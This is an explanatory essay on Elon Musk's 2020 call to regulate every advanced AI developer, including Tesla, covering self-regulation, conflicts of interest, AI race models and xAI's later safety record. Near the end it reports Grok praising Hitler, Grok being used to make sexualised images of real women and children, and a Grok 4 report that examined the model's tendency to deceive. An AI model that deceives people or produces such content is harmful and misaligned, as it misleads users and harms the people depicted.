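# Regulating AI Developers: Elon Musk's Call to Include Tesla, Self-Regulation and Conflicts of Interest

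## Musk's 2020 call to regulate every AI developer, Tesla included

On 17 February 2020 Elon Musk, the head of the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on Twitter, "All orgs developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla." No US agency was then responsible for supervising the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and those companies mostly set their own safety rules. Musk had been telling politicians for years that governments should step in, but this time he named his own company as one that should be regulated.

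Musk objected to self-regulation, and it is still an open question whether a developer's own promises are enough or whether somebody outside the company has to check them. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of the largest US AI companies signed a set of safety standards, which are voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

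### The posts and the article behind them

Musk was reacting to a profile of OpenAI, the San Francisco AI laboratory he had co-founded in 2015. Karen Hao, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, had spent three days in its office and interviewed nearly three dozen people. She concluded that competition and the need for money had eroded the openness OpenAI promised at its founding. Musk responded that OpenAI "should be more open" and that every AI developer should be regulated, including Tesla. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns that all A.I. must be regulated, even at Tesla* (2020) reported both posts. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk* (2020), he then answered "both" when asked whether the rules should come from individual governments or from a global organisation such as the United Nations. The next day, another user complained that OpenAI had presented itself as a nonprofit and now wanted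 to license closed technology, and Musk replied that these were "reasonable concerns".

In *Elon Musk just criticized the artificial intelligence company he helped found*, Holmes reported that Musk's confidence in OpenAI on safety was "not high" and that he singled out Dario Amodei for criticism. Amodei then led the laboratory's strategy, and later co-founded a rival developer, Anthropic, which he runs today. Holmes reported no grounds for Musk's judgement of him. The remark helps to explain Musk's call for regulation, because an outsider who doubts a laboratory's leaders and has no seat on its board can do little except complain or ask the state to act.

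### What Tesla and OpenAI were building in 2020

Tesla's main AI product was Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steered, accelerated and braked while the driver stayed responsible for the car. Customers could pay extra for a package called "Full Self-Driving", which still required an attentive driver. The software used neural networks, programs that learn from examples, which Tesla trained on camera footage from customers' cars and ran on a chip it had designed. Autopilot was advanced AI in the sense that it had to interpret a street in real time, and an error could kill someone. It was far from the general reasoning machine that Musk usually meant when he spoke of a threat to civilisation.

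OpenAI's stated goal was artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Its best-known product was GPT-2, a model that writes text. OpenAI held back the full version in February 2019, citing the risk of misuse, and released it that November. GPT-3, a far larger successor, followed three months after Musk's posts. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, but in 2019 it created a company whose early investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of Hao's profile by the education company DeepLearning.AI, presented the profit cap, the Microsoft deal and the withheld GPT-2 code as parts of one story in which OpenAI let ambition override its principles.

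In February 2020, Musk ran Tesla and was its largest shareholder, but he no longer held any office at OpenAI, which he had co-founded and helped to fund in its early years. He had left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and OpenAI said at the time that he was leaving to avoid conflicts with Tesla's AI work, according to Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*. (Some of the 2020 coverage dates the departure to 2017 or 2019, but Huddleston was writing in the week of the announcement.) Musk later added, as Holmes reported, that he disagreed with the laboratory's direction and regarded Tesla's AI teams as its direct competitors. He was therefore asking governments to regulate a laboratory that he had helped to fund, had fallen out with and was competing against. Including Tesla in his call partly answered the suspicion that he wanted regulation to hold back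 a competitor.

### How Musk had argued for regulation since 2015

Musk dates his lobbying to a meeting with President Barack Obama. In April 2023 he wrote that he had used their only one-on-one meeting to encourage AI regulation, not to promote his companies. Mollman (2023) reported the post in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’* and mentioned a dinner between the two men in San Francisco in February 2015.

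OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, challenged the claim in April 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit. According to the courtroom notes in techyes' *Musk’s broader AI safety commitment (or lack thereof) comes up* (2026), Savitt asked whether any press report or White House statement supported Musk's version of the conversation. He also asked whether Musk had ever posted about AI regulation. Musk did not know offhand, though his February 2020 posts had made headlines. Musk lost the case, as Tabios (2026) reported in May in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

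In December 2026 Obama corroborated part of Musk's account, recalling that Musk had warned him at the White House in 2015 that AI could destroy humanity. The evidence that Musk also asked for a regulator is weaker. Haberler's *Obama, Musk'ın 2015'te yapay zeka riski uyarısı yaptığını açıkladı* (2026) attributed the account of that request to Musk alone, while IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warned Barack Obama 11 Years Ago* (2026) attributed it to both men.

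When Musk and others launched OpenAI later in 2015, he presented it as an alternative to sitting on the sidelines or encouraging regulatory oversight, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Says All Advanced AI Development Should Be Regulated*. On 20 November 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had emailed Musk a plan for a board made up of the two of them, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders to be added later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". OpenAI published the email in December 2024 as part of its own account of its quarrel with Musk. OpenAI chose which documents to include, but the email shows that Musk was considering an internal safeguard in the same year that, by his account, he asked the president for an external one.

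Musk made his fullest public argument for regulating AI on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of US state governors. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, reported two parts of it, one of them about timing. Regulation usually follows harm, but Musk told the governors that reacting after AI caused harm would be too late, because AI threatened civilisation as a whole. He said that car accidents, plane crashes, bad medicines and unsafe food had never done so.

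The other argument is about competition, and it bears more directly on Tesla. If one company slows down to test its system more carefully, its shareholders see rivals pull ahead and ask, in Musk's words, "why aren't you developing AI faster? Because your competitor is." The company then speeds up again or loses its investors. A regulator can prevent this by telling every team to pause at once, so that none falls behind. Musk concluded that regulators have to do this "for all the teams in the game".

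By Musk's 2017 reasoning, exempting any one team, including his own, would put the pressure back on all the others, so the rules have to cover Tesla too. His timing argument fits Tesla less well, because in 2017 he used car accidents as his example of the ordinary kind of harm, and a car accident is the most likely way for Tesla's software to hurt anyone.

Musk sounded milder three weeks later, on a Tesla earnings call in August 2017. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) quotes him saying that the public deserved "at least insight from the government" into any risk it faced, and that insight "is different from oversight". Insight here means learning what developers are doing, while oversight means acting on that knowledge. Musk thought officials should gain insight first and then decide which rules public safety needs. He denied that he wanted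 to stop AI development.

The two statements are compatible if they describe stages, in which the government first gathers information and later gains the power to halt development. But they would justify very different laws. A duty to report to the government would be a small burden on a developer, whereas a power to make every developer wait could cause one to lose its lead. Musk did not say in August how long the first stage should last, or what finding would trigger the second. By March 2018 he was asking an audience in Austin, Texas, why there was "no regulatory oversight" of a technology he called more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as Digital Trends recalled.

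### What Musk left undefined, and how people reacted

Musk's 2020 posts left the scope of regulation, the rules and the regulator open. He did not define "advanced AI", so a reader could not tell whether he meant only laboratories like OpenAI or also university groups, defence contractors and every car maker with a lane-keeping system. He named no rules, and might have wanted licences, compulsory tests, disclosure or something else. In the same weeks, civil-liberties groups were pressing for another kind of AI regulation, bans or more transparency on facial recognition, which has little to do with pausing a race between laboratories. Musk's answer of "both" endorsed regulation at two levels of government but named no body at either. Tesla already answered to the US road-safety agency for the safety of its cars, and Musk did not say whether he thought that was sufficient or wanted a new AI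 regulator as well.

Musk had not proposed any specific rules, so commentators argued about his motive. Futurism remarked that industries often call for rules on themselves in order to keep government regulators "off their backs." The worry is that a company that volunteers for rules early gets to help write them, and then cites them when anyone suggests something stricter. The same charge could be made against Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who had called for more AI regulation in the *Financial Times* a month earlier. Futurism still gave Musk some credit for campaigning for limits on autonomous weapons and for being more effective on AI rules than most. His posts alone cannot settle whether the suspicion was fair, because it concerns what the rules would say.

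An older line of criticism rejected the premise that AI is unusually dangerous. The Next Web noted that Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had called Musk's push for prompt regulation "nuts". Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2017 that people who spread fear of AI were "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited", according to Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*. If AI carries no unusual danger, there is little case for a special regulator, whatever Musk's motives. However, Facebook was itself a large AI developer and would have been subject to rules for all developers, so both sides of this exchange had money at stake.

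### Three terms and two questions

A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money or loyalty, could improperly influence a judgement that someone has a duty to make. A parent who referees their own child's football match has a conflict of interest even if every decision is correct, because loyalty to the child could influence those decisions.

Musk's seat on OpenAI's board gave him a real conflict of interest. As a director he had a duty to judge what was good for OpenAI, but as head of Tesla he gained if the best AI engineers came to Tesla instead. Resigning removed that conflict, though accounts differ on whether it was his main reason for leaving. Mollman, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, described a power struggle with Altman. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI argued at the 2026 trial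 that Musk had been content with a for-profit OpenAI while he expected to control it.

*Self-regulation* means rules that a company or industry writes, checks and enforces for itself. A restaurant regulates itself when its manager writes the hygiene rules, inspects the kitchen and decides what to do about a dirty fridge. OpenAI did the same with GPT-2. It first judged the full model too risky to publish, then decided nine months later to release it, and no outsider had the authority to overrule either decision.

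*Outside oversight* is checking by a body that the developer does not control, whether or not that body has legal power to compel the developer. Examples from the restaurant business are a city health inspector, who can close a restaurant, and a consumer magazine, which can only test the food and print the results.

In these terms, the dispute comes down to two questions. The first is whether rules should bind a company whose head warns about AI or criticises regulators. Musk has done both. Reuters' *Musk* (2023) observed that he had often clashed with securities and road-safety regulators yet wanted the government to regulate AI. The pressure he described in 2017 comes from shareholders and rivals, and it continues even when the person in charge is worried. This is a good reply to the argument that a chief executive who fears the technology will take more care than the law would demand,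 so that rules would only add costs. A critic of regulators may be right that an agency is slow or incompetent, but that is a reason to repair the agency and very little evidence that the critic's own product is safe.

The second question is whether developers' own rules can be enough. That depends on who writes the rules, who checks that the company follows them, who pays the checker and who can stop a release. Under the plan in Altman's 2015 email, OpenAI's board would have filled nearly all of these roles. Musk's position has changed since 2020. By July 2026 he wanted rival laboratories to review the most advanced models before release, with the government as a last resort, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

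## Where a developer's interests and the public's diverge

Musk told the governors in 2017 that a company that stops to test its system falls behind one that does not. A company normally pays for only part of the damage its products do, so it has more reason to rush than it would if it paid for all of it. Most of the case for outside oversight of AI developers is based on this.

### Release now or test first

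Suppose a developer has finished a model and can either release it today or spend a few more months testing it. Let *b* be the company's gain from releasing today, *p* the amount by which the extra testing would reduce the probability of an accident, and *H* the harm such an accident would do. Let *λ* be the share of that harm the company itself would bear, whether through damages, fines, lost customers or a fall in its value.

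The extra testing prevents an expected harm of *p* times *H*. The public therefore wants the company to test if

*pH* > *b*

while the company, which counts only its own share, tests if

*λpH* > *b*

When *b* lies between *λpH* and *pH*, the company does best by releasing a model the public would prefer it to hold back. This can happen even if nobody at the company is careless or dishonest.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *b* be $200 million, *p* one percentage point, *H* $100 billion and *λ* 5%. Testing then prevents an expected harm of $1 billion, five times what the company gains by hurrying. But the company's share of that harm is only $50 million, so it releases the model and comes out $150 million ahead on average. Other people bear the remaining $950 million. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than those who chose the activity. The company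 would wait only if its share of the harm exceeded *b*/(*pH*), which here is 20%.

The public's side of the calculation omits any gain to users from an earlier release, because *b* counts only the company's gain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and for some patients a few months' delay would matter a great deal. In the example, testing stops being worthwhile for the public once users' gain from the earlier release passes $800 million. The inequality therefore shows that the company and the public can disagree about when to stop testing, not that more testing is always better.

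A natural remedy is to make the company pay for everything, which would set *λ* at 100%. Bankruptcy gets in the way. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed injurers who cannot pay the full amount for which a court finds them liable. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so *λ* can never exceed the company's worth divided by *H*. A developer worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of harm pays 10% at most, half of what it would take to make it wait. In fact, at these numbers no developer worth less than $20 billion would ever wait, however terrible the accident, because one percentage point of its whole worth is less than $200 million. The largest technology companies could pay far more than that, but a larger disaster would exhaust them as well. (Compulsory insurance would raise the limit, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a case for it.)

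It is hard to measure *λ* for real AI developers, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence. It surveyed 272 AI experts on who was exposed to 24 kinds of AI risk and who should address them. For nearly all the risks, the experts rated users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable. They rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly through liability, damage to reputation and regulatory action. Yet they gave the developers of general-purpose models, along with governments and standards bodies, most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. These ratings are opinions on a five-point scale and can't be converted into a value of *λ*, but they are consistent with one above zero and well below one.

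### Two companies that would both rather test

Now suppose two such companies, A and B, compete, and the $200 million is business that the first to release takes from the other. A company that rushes still bears its $50 million share of the expected harm. The table shows each company's expected result in millions of dollars.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −200, B: +150 |
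| **A rushes** | A: +150, B: −200 | A: −50, B: −50 |

If B tests, A gains $150 million by rushing and nothing by testing. If B rushes, A loses $50 million by rushing and $200 million by testing. A does better by rushing either way, and so does B, so both rush. Neither gets ahead, so neither collects the $200 million, and each loses $50 million when they would have lost nothing if both had tested. The expected loss to outsiders doubles to $1.9 billion. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

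A law that made both companies test would save each of them $50 million. But if A tested while its rival rushed, A would be $150 million worse off than if it had rushed too. A company can therefore refuse to restrain itself and still lobby, without hypocrisy, for a law that restrains everyone. The law needs a penalty, because a mutual promise without one leaves the payoffs unchanged, and each company would still gain by breaking it. An expected fine above $150 million would make testing the better choice whatever the rival does.

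People inside the industry describe their position similarly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They said that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down. Two months later Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, but he wrote that common limits on the pace of progress would need the participation of the whole industry and, in some cases, government support.

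A national law covers only the companies under its jurisdiction, and governments can face the same pressure to compete as companies do. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials who cannot accept falling behind a rival state might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

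The conclusion also depends on the numbers in the table. Advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence see a prisoner's dilemma, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that it is real. They argue that racing raises the racer's own risks, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that racing provokes the opponent to race. In the two-company example, testing becomes the better choice for A as soon as its own expected loss from rushing exceeds $200 million. Whether real developers are above or below that threshold is an empirical question that game theory cannot settle.

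*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continually adjust their speed of development and can respond to each other, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. When that danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last. When the danger is high enough, restraint is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies, even without government involvement. This is about the best theoretical case for leaving developers unregulated. However, the incentive for restraint depends on the disaster ruining the firms themselves, so it does little to prevent accidents that ruin other people but leave the developer solvent. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm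 can then build a longer lead before its rival responds.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, extending the two-company case to any number of teams. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

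In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* equal teams. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that fraction is above 1. Adding teams lowers *s*, because a team that will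 probably lose has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
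| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

In the 2013 model, development is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that can see a rival close behind it has a reason to drop precautions, and a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about openness, because firms that can watch and respond to each other over time can punish a rival for speeding up. In the 2013 model each team chooses only once, so knowledge of a rival can only intensify the competition. Neither result is a reason to withhold information from a regulator, since a regulator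 can learn what each developer has built without telling its competitors.

The 2013 model is simplified. It assumes that every team dislikes every other equally and that safety trades against speed at a fixed rate, and it leaves out customers, courts and regulators. The paper notes that capabilities could be uncertain and that a gradual process could replace the single choice. The percentages in the table are results of the model, not forecasts about OpenAI or Anthropic. The model does show that teams that all want to avoid disaster can still choose a high chance of one.

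*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) combines the externality and the contest in one model to measure how much each contributes. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all three. Each laboratory takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan took a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treated it as a scenario rather than an estimate.

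A common rule that serves the laboratories' joint interest cuts that 75% chance to 6%. If the prize no longer goes to the fastest but each laboratory still ignores most of the danger it causes, the chance is 12%. If the race continues but each laboratory takes into account the full danger of its own research, it is 33%. Either change alone helps a great deal, and racing and ignoring danger reinforce each other. The chance is 53% with two racing laboratories and 81% with four or five.

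Gan also found that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories use some of the added safety to go faster. By this reasoning, the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

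### What the developer knows, and what it wants to believe

The argument so far assumes that everyone knows *p*, the accident probability that testing would remove. In practice the developer can estimate it much better than outsiders can. Its staff train the model, see it fail, run most of the tests and choose which results to publish. A court or agency that wants to make the company pay for a risk must first learn about it, often from the company. Amodei wants outside evaluators to examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products, which makes sense only if examining the product alone would miss much that an evaluator needs to know.

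A developer could exploit this advantage by lying, but it can also mislead people without meaning to. People with a stake in an answer tend to misread the evidence in their own favour, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this by having 112 people take part in the sale of a company. They worked in groups of four, as a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and everyone read the same packet. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

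On average, the sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents put it at $9.8 million. Both groups had read the same pages and were paid for accuracy, and their clients would never see these private estimates. Agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing when their side did well, also gave estimates that favored their side. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were about $4.2 million below the experts'.

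The participants were mostly young adults playing for a few dollars, and a safety engineer has more training and more at stake. But experience gives only partial protection. In another experiment by Moore and colleagues, 139 professional auditors judged doubtful accounts. Those who imagined the company had hired them approved 29% of the accounts, while those who imagined working for an outside investor approved 21%.

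Warnings about the bias do not seem to help much either. They had no effect in research before *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), because people expected the bias in their opponents and thought themselves immune. In the 1997 study, business students argued the two sides of a claim over a road accident and predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by $21,783 on average, but the gap shrank to $4,676 when the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. A company can similarly make its staff argue against a release, and this may well improve their judgement, but the company decides whether to hold the exercise and what to do with the answer.

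This kind of bias also weakens the remedy of making the company pay. Even if *λ* is 100% in the release example, so that the company bears all the harm, it will still release without more testing if it believes that *p* is below 0.2 percentage points. The true figure is one percentage point, so a company that honestly underestimates the risk by more than a factor of five will make the wrong choice.

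### Whether a worried chief executive is check enough

Some developers' leaders are among the most outspoken people on AI's dangers, which might suggest that their companies need less supervision. The argument has some force, because a leader's conscience could restrain a company as a law would, with no paperwork. Suppose a chief executive counts each dollar of harm to strangers as though it cost the company 16 cents. In the example, that adds $152 million to the company's own $50 million, which is just enough to make it wait.

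The public cannot easily tell whether a chief executive is sincere, because one who cares and one who does not can publish the same essay, and both may profit from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, wrote that readers who trust Amodei see responsible leadership in his essay, while those who don't see salesmanship. Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than words, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

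Leaders also leave, and their successors take over the same models and investors but may not share their concerns. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, so any caution he would have brought to the release of later models was lost. Leaders who stay can change their minds. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023 but had since become necessary. He may have been right both times, but a safeguard that depends on one person's opinion changes whenever that opinion does. Legislatures also change their laws, but they have to do so in public.

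Even a sincere leader who is never replaced does not set the pace of development alone. In the two-company table, A's good intentions do not change what B gains by rushing. In the behavioural study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A laboratory game differs greatly from a company with billions of dollars at stake, but the finding matches what employees of the frontier companies wrote about their own position. It suggests that a leader's caution may weaken just when a rival pulls ahead.

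The old principle that no one should judge their own case would also apply even if the developer had no rivals. It does not assume bad faith. The agents who misvalued the company in the experiment were trying to be accurate. George Loewenstein, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, began studying how professionals judge their own conflict-of-interest rules after he heard objections to a hospital's new policy and wondered whether those objections would sound ridiculous if they seemed to concern another field. His team found motivated bias among physicians and financial planners. Loewenstein still wanted professionals to help draft their own rules, and AI developers could likewise supply the evidence for a release decision without having the final say. Officials have interests too, and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a reason to check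 them as well.

These replies don't depend on Musk or Amodei being insincere. Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience but still calls it a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation. The law already takes this approach to other professions, requiring a licence even of surgeons who care deeply about their patients.

### What pulls a developer toward caution

For many ordinary harms, the divergence may be small. A company that sells a coding assistant loses customers if the assistant deletes their files, so it has good reason to test for that. Liability works well when the company can pay for the harm and a victim can show who caused it. A car crash usually meets both conditions, which makes Tesla's case easier than that of a laboratory whose worst accident could cause many times more damage than it could pay for. Customers and courts do least to prevent harms that are rare and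 enormous, or that fall on people who never bought the product. Customers learn little about such harms until they happen, and by then the company may have no money left to pay for them.

Amodei makes the fullest case that competition can reward safety, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". He wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says that once a few have, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media. In the example, losing good engineers by rushing would lower *b*, and a large enough loss would make the company wait. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company, and the effect can only reach practices that recruits and customers can see. Amodei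 also says the race to the bottom is "very real", and the same essay proposes legislation.

Developers' expertise is another argument in their favour, because an agency that understands a model poorly may require tests that remove little risk. If the tests in the example reduced the probability of an accident by only a tenth of a percentage point, they would prevent $100 million of expected harm but cost $200 million, leaving the public worse off.

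Another objection is that a large company may ask for rules that hurt it a little because they hurt its smaller competitors a lot, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent* explains how fixed costs have this effect and includes AI companies among its examples. In a hypothetical case, a compliance department costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in annual sales and 40% at one with $50 million.

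A commentary in Fortune, *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), cites Harvard Kennedy School researchers who calculated that a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs would turn a start-up's operating margin from plus 13% to minus 7%. If revenue stayed the same, those figures imply that compliance took a tenth of it before the rise, which is already a heavy burden. It is still plausible that higher compliance costs reduce start-ups' margins, and any closures that result would reduce competition.

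Karpf makes a version of this charge against Amodei, who he says wants the government to require the whole industry to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would benefit Anthropic, but a company that had adopted these practices because it thought them necessary would propose the same rule, so the benefit proves little about the motive. A rule can both prevent accidents and handicap competitors, and lawmakers have to weigh both effects regardless of who proposed it. They can reduce the handicap by exempting companies below a threshold of revenue or computing power, because companies too small to affect the race give the others no reason to hurry. Musk proposed no such threshold in his 2020 post.

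## What Musk said and did about AI rules after 2020

When Musk wrote his 2020 post, Tesla was the main AI developer he ran. In 2023 he founded another, xAI, which builds general-purpose models and competes with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Rules for every advanced developer would now cover both companies, and his statements since then can be compared with how xAI acted when no law compelled it.

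### From the pause letter to California's safety bill

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and that Musk had helped to fund, published an open letter. Musk and the other signatories asked every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Musk had registered xAI as a company in Nevada on 9 March. He announced it in July, and it launched a chatbot, Grok, in November.

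A person who wants everyone to stop may still prepare in case nobody does, so these dates do not prove bad faith. But the pause would have slowed Musk very little. OpenAI already had a model at the proposed limit, while xAI had no model and could have spent the six months hiring engineers and buying chips.

Musk next proposed an independent body that would observe the leading AI companies and sound the alarm if it had concerns. He described the idea to reporters at the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. The next day he told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that some people in Silicon Valley would find a referee annoying but that having one was a good thing. Unlike a football referee, who can send a player off, the body Musk described could only watch and warn. That role was close to the "insight" he had asked for on Tesla's 2017 earnings call and well short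 of the power to make every company pause.

On 26 August 2024 Musk went further and wrote that California should probably pass a particular bill, SB 1047. He described this as a tough decision that would upset some people. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules and caused or imminently threatened serious harm.

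OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments. xAI was then installing about 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis to train Grok 3, a model that by outside estimates exceeded the bill's computing threshold. Musk had announced in July that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X from California to Texas, but a Texas headquarters would not have exempted xAI, because the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, intended it to cover any developer doing business in California. The legislature passed the bill within days. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were.

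Musk's support for SB 1047 is the best evidence that he meant what he wrote in 2020. Unlike his post, the bill had definitions, duties and penalties, and his own company would have had to comply with it.

### What xAI did without a law

xAI was one of sixteen companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a *safety framework*, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its draft of February 2025 applied only to future models that it was not yet developing. The company planned to finish a revised version within three months but missed that deadline, and published the final framework on 20 August.

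In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The day before, the version of Grok that answers posts on X had praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update. Rival laboratories usually publish a report of their safety tests when they release a major model, but xAI published none for Grok 4. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called it "reckless".

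Both critics worked for competitors, and other developers had also fallen short on safety reporting. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that spring without a safety report, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had not shared the results, so outsiders could not judge the tests. The company published a report on Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the release. It covered biological, chemical and cyber risks as well as the model's tendency to deceive.

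The lapse is awkward for Musk because competition does not excuse it. He told the governors in 2017 that a company can't slow down alone, and a developer who believes that may reasonably wait for a law before delaying a model. But publishing the results of tests already done takes a few days of staff time and doesn't help a rival. It would also have given outsiders the kind of insight that Musk wanted a referee to have.

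xAI also stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, the body through which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta exchange safety research and information about threats. Its attitude to Europe was mixed. In July 2025 it signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and at the same time attacked other parts of the EU's rules as harmful to innovation.

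In January 2026, X users used Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. xAI first limited the image tool to paying customers. It imposed broader restrictions in the middle of the month, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British communications regulator had opened an investigation. In this case, outside pressure seems to have led xAI to restrict Grok more than its own policies had.

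Musk's companies have also gone to court against state AI laws:

- X sued California in November 2024 over a law that made large platforms remove or label deceptive AI-made election content. A federal judge struck the law down in August 2025, by which time xAI owned X.
- xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data, which it said would expose trade secrets and compel speech. A judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued.
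- xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against discrimination by automated systems, and the US Justice Department joined in on xAI's side. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, before it took effect.

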